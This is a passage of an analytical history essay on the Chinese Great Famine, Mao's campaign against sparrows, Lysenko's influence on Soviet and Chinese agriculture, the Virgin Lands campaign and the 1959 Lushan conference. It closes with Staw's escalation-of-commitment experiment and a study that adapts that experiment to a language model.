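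Transport may explain part of the same pattern. The historian Anthony Garnaut mapped the famine using the ages of people in the 2000 census and linked its severity to areas that planners had designated as having surplus grain and to the railways and waterways that could carry it. According to History Today's *Famine Within Reach*, the trade ministry told officials to collect grain where moving it would cost no more than half its value, and death rates were higher near railways and canals. Meng and colleagues find that, among equally fertile counties, those further from railways and cities had more survivors. Planners seem to have taken the most grain from productive places that were easy to reach.

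Each of these estimates leaves more than half the deaths unexplained. The fear and the impossible targets of the Leap must account for some of them, but their effects overlap with those of the quotas. For example, a fixed quota would have been deadlier in a county whose secretary was too frightened to ask for relief.

### Why the harvest kept falling

The quota rule explains who went hungry after a bad harvest, but not why the harvest was bad. In a working paper that Li and Yang later revised and published in 2005, An and colleagues argue that the harvest was bad because the government had planned for an increase in farm productivity that never came.

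In their model, a government wants to industrialise quickly and believes collective farming will raise productivity by 40 percent, when it lowers it by 5 percent. Since farming seems to need fewer people, the government moves workers into industry and raises the grain quota. Output falls at once because there are fewer farm workers. The peasants keep too little food, so they are weaker the following year and output falls further, even though by then the government has discovered its mistake and sent workers back.

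China's figures follow a similar course. The farm workforce shrank by 38 million between 1957 and 1958, and farms sowed less grain in 1959. Grain output fell by 15 percent in 1959 and another 16 percent in 1960. Using data from 25 provinces, An and colleagues estimate that when peasants kept 10 percent less grain, the next harvest was about 4 percent smaller. At that rate, the richer region in the example, left with 36 percent less than its allowance, would lose more than a tenth of its next harvest just because people were too weak to work.

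The working paper attributes about half the collapse in grain output to hunger caused by over-collection, more than a quarter to the diversion of workers and land, and about 16 percent to bad weather. The published version names the same main causes, but the exact shares are best treated as provisional. They are shares of lost grain, so they cannot be added to the 32 to 43 percent in Meng and colleagues, which is a share of deaths.

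Together, the two explanations imply that the peasants' situation would get worse. Planners working from figures two years old would still expect the harvests of the good years while hunger was making each new crop smaller. A second bad year would therefore widen the gap between expected and actual harvests unless somebody intervened, as the government began to do in 1960.

### What the rule needed in order to kill

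Fixed quotas do not have to cause famine. China kept much the same system after 1961 but took a much smaller share of the harvest, about 10 percent in 1965 compared with almost 30 percent in 1960. Output per person later dropped by 5 to 10 percent several times without another famine. In the example, an allowance of 245 kilograms instead of 220 would have left the richer region with 165 kilograms after the same bad harvest, but the state would also have collected less grain in good years.

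With so little food to spare in the late 1950s, survival depended on correcting the quotas quickly. A Standing Committee of about seven men made nearly all procurement decisions, and Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six times a year. Messages could take weeks to reach an outlying collective. If the committee had learned the size of each harvest as soon as it was in, and had been willing to act, it could have lowered the quotas before collectors took the grain.

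Households also could not store their own food, so they had only the state to rely on in a shortage. When the government retreated from the Great Leap Forward, it let them store and cook their own food again and plant strips of sweet potatoes, and officials sometimes ignored black-market trade. These small private reserves helped people survive until the next harvest. Meng and colleagues suspect that similar conditions contributed to the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933, including in Ukraine.

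Finally, villages had no right to refuse. Collectives delivered their quotas even when this left them too little to eat, partly because they feared punishment and partly because they trusted the party's promise to end famine and had seen it send relief before. If the richer region in the example could have held back 25 kilograms per person, its people would have kept 165 kilograms each. The missing deliveries would also have alerted Beijing to the bad harvest that same autumn, more than a year before verified figures arrived.

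## The campaign to exterminate sparrows

Insects probably ate some of the grain missing from China's harvests between 1959 and 1961, because people had killed most of the sparrows that normally ate the insects. The government had ordered the killing as part of its Four Pests campaign against rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Nobody in China knew what would happen if the sparrows disappeared, but Mao gave the order to the whole country without first trying it in a few places. Falsified figures did not cause this mistake.

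### Farmers' complaints and biologists' warnings

In 1955, while Mao was drafting a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers complained to him, with some reason, that sparrows ate their grain. Geng Jin (2023), in *近代以來“麻雀問題”的全球化與滅雀運動*, a history of campaigns against sparrows around the world, cites a 1954 letter from Changsha claiming that the birds had damaged 35 percent of the ears in the early rice crop. Geng suspects such claims were exaggerated, because officials struggling to introduce a second rice crop each year found it convenient to blame sparrows.

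That November, Mao and fifteen regional party secretaries agreed on a draft plan to eliminate the four pests within seven years. The draft called for more study of crows before deciding whether to exterminate them, but not for any study of sparrows. In December, according to China in Perspective's *除四害 麻雀遭殃* (2015), Mao told provincial committees to have local party secretaries examine the plan.

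Zoologists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences estimated that a sparrow ate about three litres of grain a year. If China had two billion sparrows, they would have eaten roughly 4 million tonnes, or 2 percent of a harvest of 200 million tonnes. That was worth saving, but the estimate left out the grain that sparrows protected by eating insects, which is harder to see than the grain they ate.

The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao about exterminating sparrows. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhu said Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, but had to import more sparrows after an outbreak of pests. Zhu also pointed to American and Australian cities that had imported sparrows to control insects, and asked for more research before a decision.

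The foreign evidence was more mixed than Zhu's examples suggest, and a fair-minded ruler could have read all of it and still not known what to do in China. Geng describes how Americans welcomed imported sparrows in the 1850s and 1860s because they ate caterpillars, then turned against them for eating grain and driving out native birds. In 1889 the US Department of Agriculture recommended exterminating them. German authorities had required citizens to hand in a quota of sparrow heads, and the killing went on throughout the nineteenth century.

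Chinese ornithologists soon had better evidence. In January 1956 Zheng Zuoxin, the country's leading expert on birds, had published advice in the People's Daily on killing sparrows. After zoologists argued over the question at a meeting in Qingdao later that year, he and his colleagues collected 848 sparrows from orchards and farmland and examined their stomachs. Shergalin (2015), in *История печально знаменитой компании по уничтожению воробьёв в Китае*, reports that the adults lived mostly on grass seeds in winter and damaged crops in July and August, but that insects made up as much as 95 percent of the chicks' diet. Zheng now recommended protecting grain at harvest and in storage, and leaving sparrows alone at other times of year and in cities and forests.

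The government partly agreed. A revision of the agricultural plan in 1957 said that people need not kill sparrows in cities and forests.

### The killing and the reversal

Local drives had already begun. In January 1956 young people in Fuping, a county in Shaanxi, killed more than 77,000 sparrows in two days. Officials could have used these drives as a trial by counting insects in those areas the following summer and comparing the counts with those from places that still had their sparrows. The only counts in the newspaper reports Geng cites are of dead sparrows.

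The national campaign began in 1958. On 18 May, according to *Killing Sparrows to Grow*, Mao declared that "the whole people, including five-year old children, must be mobilized". People tore down nests, smashed eggs and shot birds with slingshots. They also beat pots and drums so that sparrows could not land, and many dropped dead from exhaustion. The noise worked only if everybody made it at once, since the birds would otherwise fly somewhere quieter. When sparrows took refuge at the Polish embassy in Beijing, crowds surrounded it and drummed for two days, and the staff had to clear away the dead birds with shovels.

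The exemption for cities made little difference. Shanghai reported destroying 251,624 sparrows and eggs on 27 April 1958. In Beijing, more than two thousand scientists and staff of the Academy joined in, and Zheng himself directed some of the chasing.

The usual estimate is that the campaign killed about two billion sparrows in 1958 and 1959. Local officials had the same reasons to inflate this number as to inflate harvest figures, and VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) reports that researchers treat it with considerable scepticism. But most accounts agree that sparrows became very rare. An agricultural chemist in Chongqing recalled that a restaurant had to stop serving its speciality, salted sparrows on a stick, and that plant protection officials recorded more pests in 1959. In many large cities that year, insects stripped the trees bare.

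On 27 November 1959 the Academy sent Mao a cautious report on sparrows, in which it wrote that scientists did not entirely agree and that whether the birds did more good than harm depended on the place and season. Mao had the report circulated at a party meeting two days later, and the Academy held two conferences on the subject. In March 1960 he ordered people to stop killing sparrows and to kill bedbugs instead.

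Mao reversed himself on sparrows about seven months before he began to retreat from the Great Leap Forward. The order was easy to change because it meant replacing one pest with another on a list, and because the Academy had not accused anyone in its report of lying about the harvest. Even so, Vice-Premier Tan Zhenlin said in 1960 that the achievements of the campaign were clear and that crop yields were growing steadily.

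Withdrawing the order could not bring back the birds. China is said to have imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, but Frank and colleagues could trace the story only to popular writing and a book chapter by the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. If the story is true, China imported one sparrow for every 8,000 it claimed to have killed.

### Why the insects took time to multiply

Ecologists describe this kind of delay with the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for a predator and its prey. Let x be the number of crop pests and y the number of birds and other animals that eat them:

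dx/dt = rx − αxy

dy/dt = βxy − Dy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Pests multiply at rate r, and predators eat them at a rate that depends on α and on how often the two meet. Predators raise more young when they eat pests, at a rate set by β, and die at rate D. Both populations stay constant when y = r/α and x = D/β.

Suppose people suddenly kill a fifth of the predators. There are as many pests that day as before, so the crop looks no worse. But the remaining predators eat only 80 percent of the pests they would need to eat to keep the pest population steady, so it grows at a rate of 0.2r. If r is 1 per month and continued killing keeps the predators at 80 percent of their original number, there are 22 percent more pests after one month, 82 percent more after three months, and more than three times as many after six.

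If people stop killing the predators, the predators feed on the extra pests, and their numbers recover and eventually overshoot. The two populations then rise and fall in cycles. But sparrows could not recover while people were still destroying their nests.

Frank and colleagues ran the model 2,000 times with different parameters, cutting the number of predators by 1 to 20 percent. Crop damage rose by up to 40 percent. Their estimate of China's losses falls within this range, but so would almost any plausible estimate. The model also leaves out the grain that sparrows eat, and its predators starve without pests, whereas adult sparrows can live on seeds. The model does explain why an official who inspected the fields just after the killing would probably have concluded that the campaign had worked.

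### Comparing counties with many and few sparrows

Nobody counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so Frank and colleagues estimated where they had lived. They used modern birdwatchers' sightings to identify the climate and soil in which sparrows occur, then scored every county by how well it matched those conditions. Counties with high scores should have had more sparrows to lose. For harvests, they used gazetteers, local histories that committees of county experts compiled mostly in the 1990s, when nobody had a quota to meet. These gave rice or wheat figures for 610 rural counties.

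They then compared how the two kinds of county changed after 1958. Death rates show how this works:

| Deaths per thousand people a year | 1954 to 1957 | 1958 to 1961 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties less suitable for sparrows | 11.8 | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| Counties more suitable for sparrows | 12.3 | 21.2 | 8.9 |

The famine raised death rates everywhere, so the loss of sparrows does not account for all of the 8.9 increase. Subtracting the increase in counties less suitable for sparrows leaves 2.8 deaths per thousand a year. The full statistical model, which compares each county with its own past and gives more weight to populous counties, gives a difference of 5.1.

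Between 1958 and 1961, rice harvests fell by a further 5.3 percent and wheat harvests by a further 8.7 percent for each standard deviation increase in suitability for sparrows. Across the country, these losses add up to about 27 million tonnes of rice and wheat over three years, or 19.6 percent of the national shortfall in those crops. That is about 9 million tonnes a year, more than twice what the Academy estimated two billion sparrows would have eaten.

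The timing fits the ecology fairly well. Among the 229 counties that reported rice harvests every year from 1955 to 1962, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost about 1 percent of its rice in 1958, 5 percent in 1959, 9 percent in 1960 and 11 percent in 1961. Only the last two losses are clearly distinguishable from zero. Sweet potato harvests rose in the counties more suitable for sparrows after the government let families plant the crop. Sweet potatoes grow underground, where locusts cannot easily reach them.

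The state made these losses deadlier. Between 1957 and 1959, its share of the harvest rose by about 3 percentage points more in counties more suitable for sparrows. Quotas that were not adjusted as harvests fell would explain part of this, but Frank and colleagues find that the state also collected more grain. They think planners expected bigger harvests once the sparrows were gone, and so asked for more grain from the counties that were losing most. The state did not cut its share in those counties until 1961.

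In 1960, each additional standard deviation of suitability for sparrows meant 3.3 more deaths per thousand people. Frank and colleagues multiply this effect by each county's suitability and population, do the same for 1959 and 1961, and add up the results. They estimate a national toll of 1.95 million deaths, about 6.5 percent of all deaths in the famine. They think the loss of sparrows would probably have killed fewer people if the state had collected less grain.

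### How far to trust the estimates

The figure of nearly two million deaths is close to the top of the study's range. Other reasonable versions of the calculation put the share of deaths as low as 1.8 percent, or about 550,000 people. The estimates for crop losses range from 13 to 26 percent of the national shortfall. The death toll is also statistically less certain than the crop losses. It relies on the exact suitability score, and with that score the estimated effect on deaths for 1958 to 1961 as a whole is smaller than its standard error.

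The harvest results hardly change after allowing for counties' suitability for rice and wheat, which is only weakly related to their suitability for sparrows. This is evidence against the explanation that sparrows like good farmland and the Great Leap did most damage there. The area sown also did not fall in the counties suitable for sparrows, so a shortage of farm workers probably doesn't explain their losses.

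Zealous officials might have killed more sparrows and also done more harm in other ways. Across provinces, reported sparrow killings had no clear relationship with the size of the 1957 purge or the growth of steel production. They rose with attendance at communal canteens, though Frank and colleagues attribute this to three unusual provinces. The rice losses still appear when they allow for all these differences and for separate trends in each province, although only 260 of the 421 rice-growing counties have enough data for that analysis.

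Habitat suitability scores cannot show what happened in the fields, and no county kept systematic records of insects, so the claim that losing sparrows led to more pests and less grain is inferred from where and when harvests fell. The scores might also be for the wrong bird, since Frank and colleagues call the house sparrow the dominant species, but Zheng's 1957 study was about the tree sparrow. In a test on 518 American bird species, suitability scores did predict how many birds observers counted, but that result would not support the Chinese scores if they were for the wrong sparrow.

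The rice figures have another weakness. In the full sample, harvests in sparrow-friendly counties were as far behind in 1956, two years before the national campaign, as in 1959, both relative to 1957. The 1956 gap is much smaller among the counties that reported every year, so it may come partly from changes in which counties reported. The evidence that losing sparrows reduced harvests is good, but the size of the reduction is quite uncertain.

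### Trying a policy in a few counties first

Much of this uncertainty exists because the order applied everywhere. No county was told to keep its sparrows, so Frank and colleagues can only compare counties that lost many birds with counties that lost few. If locusts bred where many birds were lost and flew to where few were, both groups of counties would have suffered and the comparison would understate the damage.

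A fairly large trial would have avoided this problem. Suppose that killing sparrows costs a county 9 percent of its grain, and that harvests typically vary by 15 percent for other reasons. With ten counties killing sparrows and ten leaving them alone, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/10) ≈ 6.7 percent, so a 9 percent loss could easily be due to chance. With fifty counties in each group, the standard error falls to 3 percent, and the loss would be fairly clear. China had about 1,500 agricultural counties, so the other 1,400 could have waited for the result. Counting insects as well as grain would probably have given an answer sooner.

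The trial would also have had to last at least two harvests, because in the first year farmers would have seen fewer birds on the grain and only a small increase in insects, and an impatient government might have declared success.

A more intelligent planner could have predicted from Zheng's samples of sparrow stomachs that pests would increase, but not by how much. That would have required knowing how fast each pest bred and what else ate it. Nobody had measured these things across China, so even honest subordinates could not have reported them.

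Zhu and Zheng could publish their objections, but they had no power to delay the order until someone had tested it. A delay would have required an institution that Mao could not overrule, such as a court or a scientific body. Defending sparrows became dangerous during the Cultural Revolution, when critics accused Zheng of using the birds to oppose Mao.

After 1978, China's leaders moved away from mass campaigns and began to try many policies in a few places before extending them. Frank and colleagues attribute the change partly to failures like the sparrow campaign. A trial limits the damage from a bad idea and leaves other regions for comparison, but officials can spoil it by choosing the most promising counties or by exaggerating the results, as they did when they reported record harvests in 1958. Leaders must also be willing to wait for the results. Some people later nicknamed China's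 zero-Covid policy "Sparrow Zero".

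## Lysenko, the Virgin Lands and science protected from criticism

Unlike Zhu Xi, who could at least argue in print against killing sparrows, Soviet biologists could not safely publish criticism of Trofim Lysenko for several years after August 1948, even though his farming methods had been failing since the 1930s.

### Chilled seed and questionnaires

Lysenko made his name in the late 1920s with vernalization. Winter wheat needs a spell of cold before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn, but a harsh winter can kill the seedlings. Lysenko's method was to soak the seed, chill it and sow it in spring. This sometimes works, but he did not discover it. Borinskaya and colleagues note that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied it earlier without seeing larger harvests.

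Lysenko promised larger harvests anyway. He also claimed that cold changed the plant's heredity, so that winter wheat would turn into spring wheat and pass the change on. This is the inheritance of acquired traits, the idea that parents hand down changes they undergo during their lives. In 1936 and 1937 he sowed winter wheat in spring. Very few plants ripened in the first year and even fewer in the second, but he took those that did as proof of his claim. It is more likely that those plants already carried genes that let them ripen, or that the weather had been cold enough for them.

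A simple, fair test of vernalization would have been to sow treated and untreated seed on many pairs of neighbouring plots and weigh both crops. But according to *The Dialectical Biologist* (Levins and Lewontin, 1987), Lysenko rejected statistics and his followers disputed the need for untreated plots. By most accounts he relied on questionnaires that farms filled in. The blog A Medley of Potpourri (2019) repeats the common claim that these were his only evidence for a 15 percent rise in wheat yields. That figure is hard to trace to a good source, but questionnaires could easily have produced a similar one.

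Suppose vernalization does nothing, but differences in soil and luck typically make a farm's treated field yield 15 percent more or less than its untreated one. Across all farms, the average difference is zero. If only the farms with good results send in their forms, and the differences follow a bell curve, the average reported gain is:

15 × √(2/π) ≈ 12 percent

Collecting more forms would not help. Ten thousand replies would still give 12 percent, and the result would look more convincing.

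The treatment also reduced germination, and the magazine Huxley reports that farms had to sow twice as much seed. If a hectare normally takes 120 kilograms of seed and yields 750 kilograms of grain, a genuine 15 percent gain would add about 112 kilograms, less than the 120 kilograms of extra seed. Yet the vernalized area grew from 2.1 million hectares in 1935, when the method had already proved impractical, to 14 million in 1940.

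### Blaming enemies

Repeated failures should weaken anyone's belief in a method. Suppose a leader puts the odds that vernalization works at 9 to 1, and a crop is four times as likely to fail if vernalization doesn't work. Each failure divides his odds by four, so after three failures they have fallen to about 1 to 7. But Lysenko said that enemies had caused his failures. A leader who believes this expects failures just as much whether or not vernalization works, so his odds stay at 9 to 1 however many crops fail.

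Stalin was ready to believe Lysenko. He was already hunting for saboteurs, and he had favoured the inheritance of acquired traits since at least 1906 (Young, 1978, *Getting Started on Lysenkoism*). He also wanted quick results after the famine. Geneticists said new crop varieties would take four or five years, but Lysenko promised them in two or three.

Nikolai Vavilov, who had collected seeds in about fifty countries, at first helped Lysenko. In 1932 he praised vernalization at an international congress (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017, *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*). He hoped the technique would make plants from different climates flower at the same time so that breeders could cross them, which was a sensible use for it in a laboratory.

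Geneticists could still criticise Lysenko's experiments at public debates in 1936 and 1939. At the 1939 debate, party officials rebuked Lysenko for using his posts against opponents but endorsed his charge that genetics was impractical. Earlier that year, in June, he and his ally Isaak Prezent, a philosopher, had complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet. Borinskaya and colleagues say the complaint prompted Vavilov's arrest, although it came fourteen months later. Memorial University's *History of Soviet Genetics* dates the arrest to August 1940 and his death sentence to July 1941. The state did not execute him, but he starved to death in prison in January 1943.

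Lysenko took over Vavilov's genetics institute. At Vavilov's plant institute, a new director dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers, and at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison. By the end of 1940, Lysenko and his allies controlled almost every major centre that could have tested his claims.

### The session of August 1948

After the Second World War, the geneticist Anton Zhebrak, who had gained influence in the party, asked British and American colleagues to criticise Lysenko's work. Their reviews impressed Soviet officials until the Cold War began in 1947, when foreign support became a reason to suspect disloyalty. Another famine had just killed about two million people, and the government again wanted someone to blame.

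In October 1947 Lysenko asked Stalin to act against the geneticists, and within four days Stalin had promised his support. Stalin had given him 200 grams of seed from branching wheat, whose ears fork and seem to hold more grain. Lysenko promised it would yield 15 tonnes per hectare, while ordinary Soviet wheat yielded 0.7 to 0.8. The Henan commune that set off China's race for record harvests in June 1958 claimed almost exactly the same yield.

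Lysenko opened the agricultural academy's session on 31 July 1948, before about 700 people, with a speech that Stalin had reviewed. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. One of them, the botanist Petr Zhukovskii, offered to accept Lysenko's method if it proved effective in practice. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Criticising him now meant opposing the party, and three of the eight recanted immediately. The geneticist Joseph Rapoport never recanted, and the party expelled him. He could not return to science for about ten years.

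That autumn, universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or were demoted. Officials also destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains, so a biologist who still doubted Lysenko might not have had the organisms needed to test his claims.

The ban was less complete than some accounts claim. Borinskaya and colleagues find that schools and universities taught genetics until 1948, although former biologists told Young in 1971 that no genetics textbook had appeared between 1938 and the early 1960s, and that generations of medical students had not learned the subject. The breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, yet he said at the session that he followed Lysenko's school.

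Party ideologists planned a similar session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but dropped it because the state needed nuclear research. Stalin would have noticed a bomb that failed to explode, which was harder to explain away than a poor harvest.

### Why Lysenko outlasted Stalin

Stalin had begun to lose patience with Lysenko by 1952, when he allowed a botanical journal to publish an article criticising Lysenko. Stalin died the following March, and Lysenko won over Nikita Khrushchev with new promises of higher yields.

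In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's control of biology. He lost the presidency of the academy, but Khrushchev kept him as a personal adviser on agriculture, and he was president again in 1961 and 1962. From 1956 physics institutes set up genetics laboratories outside the control of the academy, which Lysenko's followers still dominated.

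### How much grain the theories cost

The harm Lysenko did to Soviet biology is well documented, but the claims about his effect on food are much weaker. European Scientist quotes a 2017 article in The Atlantic that says he "probably killed more human beings than any individual scientist in history", and The Conversation contrasts flourishing Western crops with failed Russian ones. Vernalization covered only about 2 percent of Soviet cropland in 1935, two years after the great famine ended, so it cannot have caused many of the famine's deaths.

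Levins and Lewontin compiled wheat yields and, as Young reports, found no sign that Lysenko's influence had reduced them. He may still have done harm, because yields might have risen faster if breeders had been free to work. A moderate loss would also be hard to see in national figures. If vernalization had cut the harvest by 10 percent on all 14 million hectares in 1940, the country would have lost only 1.3 percent of its crop, far less than a change in the weather could cause.

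Lysenko denied that plants of the same species compete, so he had tree seeds sown in tight groups to grow windbreaks on the steppe. Young also cites an estimate that this cluster planting wasted a billion roubles. That estimate covers only the money lost on one scheme, and there is no reliable figure for the total grain lost to Lysenko's theories.

### Close planting in China

The idea that plants of one species do not compete reached China through Soviet textbooks and advisers. China officially readmitted genetics in 1956, but soon began persecuting geneticists again. In 1958 Mao included close planting and deep ploughing in eight national farming rules. Farmers were told to triple the number of seedlings in a field, and later to double it again.

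Ecologists often describe crowding with this formula:

Y = N / (a + bN)

Y is the weight of plants that a square metre produces, N is the number of plants on it, and a and b are constants, with b measuring competition between plants. If b were zero, as Lysenko's theory implies, six times as many plants would weigh six times as much. Suppose instead that plants compete and normal planting already gives 80 percent of the greatest possible weight. Planting three times as many raises this to 92 percent, and planting six times as many raises it to 96 percent, so the farmer uses six times the seed to grow a fifth more plant matter. The grain harvest may well fall, because crowded plants shade each other, rot and topple over.

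Deep ploughing probably came from the Soviet farmer Terenty Maltsev, who loosened the soil without turning it over. In China, some villages dug down a metre or more, more than four times the depth of normal ploughing. This could bury the fertile topsoil, and it took workers away from the autumn harvest of 1958.

Many farmers knew that close planting would fail, but officials produced false evidence that it worked. Some moved nearly ripe rice from several fields into one and showed it to visiting leaders as a single crop. Some of the record yields of 1958 came from such fields.

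Nobody has reliably separated the grain lost to close planting and deep ploughing from the other losses of the Great Leap Forward. But the causes that An and colleagues identify explain more than nine-tenths of the fall in output, so these methods were probably not among the main causes nationally, though they could have ruined particular villages. The government dropped the extreme versions as it retreated from the Leap.

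### Ploughing the steppe

In 1954, when the Soviet Union was short of grain, Khrushchev launched the Virgin Lands campaign to plough the dry grasslands of northern Kazakhstan and south-western Siberia. Lysenko supported the plan with a scientific memorandum. Kazakhstan's party leaders were doubtful, so Khrushchev replaced them. Hundreds of thousands of young volunteers went east and within a few years had helped plough roughly 36 million hectares, about the area of Germany.

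Drought spoiled the 1955 crop there, but in 1956 the country harvested a record 125 million tonnes of grain, up from about 82 million in 1953. About half of the 1956 harvest came from the regions with the new farmland. That October the state created a medal for the campaign, and it eventually awarded more than 1.3 million. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated an attempt to remove him and drove out his main rivals, including Vyacheslav Molotov, who had criticised the campaign.

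Lysenko won political backing with promises and loyalty, and Khrushchev's Virgin Lands campaign won it with one excellent harvest. In both cases the backing helped remove critics, which made it easier to blame later failures on something else.

Agronomists had advised leaving part of the new land fallow (unsown for a season) so that the soil could store water and farmers could clear the weeds. Aleksandr Barayev, who ran a grain institute at Shortandy in northern Kazakhstan, had studied farming on the Canadian prairies. He also recommended leaving stubble on the fields to hold the soil against the wind.

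One good year could make this advice look foolish. Suppose a farm that sows all its land harvests 1,000 kilograms per hectare in a wet year and 300 in a dry one. If it leaves a third fallow, the stored water might raise yields on the rest to 1,200 and 700. Averaged over the whole farm, that is 800 kilograms in a wet year and about 470 in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally common, the two methods produce almost the same amount of grain, but in every wet year fallow seems to waste a fifth of the crop.

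Khrushchev considered fallow land idle, and in the early 1960s he pressed farms to grow maize, peas and beet on it. Local officials had to deliver grain every autumn, so they had little reason to protect the soil for later years.

In 1963 drought struck fields that farms had ploughed year after year, and wind stripped soil from millions of hectares. The national harvest fell from 140 million tonnes to about 107 million, and the harvest in the new farming regions fell by about a third. Drought was one cause, and the country had another record harvest when the weather improved in 1964, so it was hard to tell how much of the 1963 failure was due to bad farming.

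The Soviet government bought roughly ten million tonnes of grain abroad, mostly from Canada, Australia and the United States. People queued for bread, but there was no famine. Stalin and Mao had kept exporting grain while peasants starved, whereas Khrushchev spent gold to import it. This limited the harm from a serious farming mistake, though he had ignored the advice that might have prevented it.

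In October 1964 the Central Committee removed Khrushchev. According to Young, one of the main charges against him was that agriculture had stagnated since 1958, with the Virgin Lands as the worst example. Farms in Kazakhstan then began to adopt Barayev's methods, and genetics returned to Soviet classrooms. But many of Lysenko's followers kept their posts. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. An unspoken ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

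## Why leaders kept going after the warnings at Lushan

Khrushchev rejected his agronomists' advice, but in 1959 Mao punished people for telling him things he had already accepted. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) describes how Mao condemned officials in late autumn 1958 for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had caused epidemics, starvation and deaths. He also recognized that a major cause was the pressure on officials to prove they were not rightists. Less than a year later he began a far harsher campaign against rightists, and the worst year of the famine followed.

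### The partial retreat and Peng's letter

In October 1958 Mao was concerned that 40,000 people had starved to death in the south-western province of Yunnan. The following spring he had local officials return pigs, vegetables and other property that communes had taken from villages, and he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. But he would not accept that only abandoning the Great Leap Forward could solve these problems, and wanted officials to carry on with it while treating the peasants better.

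In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province. Li Rui, Mao's secretary and a vice-minister, recalls in *No Dissent* that he expected the meeting to moderate the radical policies. On 14 July Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, sent Mao a private letter setting out the Leap's shortcomings (Peng 1959). In it he excused his bluntness by comparing himself to Zhang Fei, a rough warrior in a classic Chinese novel. Mao circulated the letter among the top leaders.

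Mao answered the warnings on 23 July in his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (Mao, 1959). He had called for 10.7 million tonnes of steel, and ninety million people had gone to work on it, many of them at small home-made furnaces. He called this a great catastrophe and said he was mainly responsible. He also admitted that nobody had estimated how much coal, iron and transport the plan would need. But he called the Great Leap Forward only a partial failure, and he mentioned shortages of vegetables, soap and hair-grips but not starvation.

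Mao said his critics were "still thirty kilometres away from the rightists" and on the verge of joining them. They had written that there was loss but also gain, and he thought they had put loss first deliberately. He said that if the newspapers printed one error from each of China's 700,000 production brigades (the work units within communes), the state would collapse, and he would lead the peasants against the government. With the defence minister present, he added that if the army would not follow him, he would raise another.

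According to Li, nobody dared to defend Peng and the few who agreed with him. Peng lost his post, and by September he had written to thank Mao for his patience in "educating and helping" him, in a letter printed in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. In another speech, Mao mocked critics who had sat through three earlier conferences without objecting and complained only when things went wrong. Officials who had kept quiet out of caution in 1958 could now be accused of opportunism if they spoke up.

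### The campaign of 1959 and 1960

The party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists in 1959 and 1960, about seven times as many as in the purge that began in 1957. It later found that 70 percent of these labels, or about 2.6 million, were wrong. The figures appear in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein, 2013), a review of a collection of party documents. Bernstein infers that many officials must have refused to take part in the violence or otherwise opposed it.

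Leniency had become dangerous for officials. In Shizhu, a county in Sichuan, a commune secretary announced that any official who did not join in beating people was a rightist. Officials tortured their subordinates to make them find hidden grain, and the subordinates tortured villagers.

In March 1959 Mao told a meeting in Shanghai that peasants would not rebel if the state took a third of their grain. In the 1959–60 season the state took 39.7 percent of a much reduced harvest. It sold some of this back to the countryside, so its net share was 28 percent.

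The campaign also stopped news of the famine from reaching Beijing. The documents include six cases in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao, the Central Committee or provincial leaders. A county secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 letters. In one of them, an official told Mao about false harvest figures and mass starvation. His superiors sent him to hard labour. Some villagers in Shizhu walked to other counties to post their complaints.

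Mao again expressed concern about deaths in spring 1960, but he did not apply the pressure needed to stop them. In October he received the report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people, or 14 percent of its population. This time he ordered investigations across the country, and the retreat from the Great Leap began, fifteen months after Peng's letter. Mao blamed lower-level officials and called the offenders class enemies.

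Bernstein's 2006 article concludes that Mao wilfully ignored the lessons of 1958 in pursuit of extreme ideological and developmental goals. The interception of letters is a poor defence against this charge, because Mao had already worked out that anti-rightist pressure led officials to starve peasants. But the deaths he knew about in 1958 were in the tens of thousands, so he could have expected similar deaths again without expecting many millions. The article makes a strong case that Mao was reckless, but a weaker one that he foresaw the scale of the famine.

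### Staw's experiment

Psychologists' general explanation for this kind of persistence is escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they are responsible for having chosen it. The American psychologist Barry Staw first demonstrated it in 1976, in an experiment with students. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) describes the experiment's design and adapts it to test a language model.

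Each student played a financial executive at a company with falling profits and two divisions, one making consumer products and the other industrial products. Half the students chose which division would receive $10 million for research, and wrote their names on each page of the material so that they would feel responsible for the decision. The other half learned that a previous executive had made the choice. Staw then gave everyone five more years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the divisions.

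This produced four groups. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that people who are responsible for a failure invest more to show themselves or others that they were right.

The difference may also come from the students' preferences. Students who chose a division presumably liked it better, while those who inherited the choice might have preferred the other one. Suppose everyone gives $12 million to the division they prefer and $8 million to the other. Students who made the first choice will give their division $12 million. If half of those who inherited a choice disagree with it, their group will give the chosen division an average of $10 million. The groups will then differ by $2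 million even though nobody is trying to justify an earlier choice. But preferences don't easily explain why the difference in Staw's experiment was much larger after bad results than after good ones.

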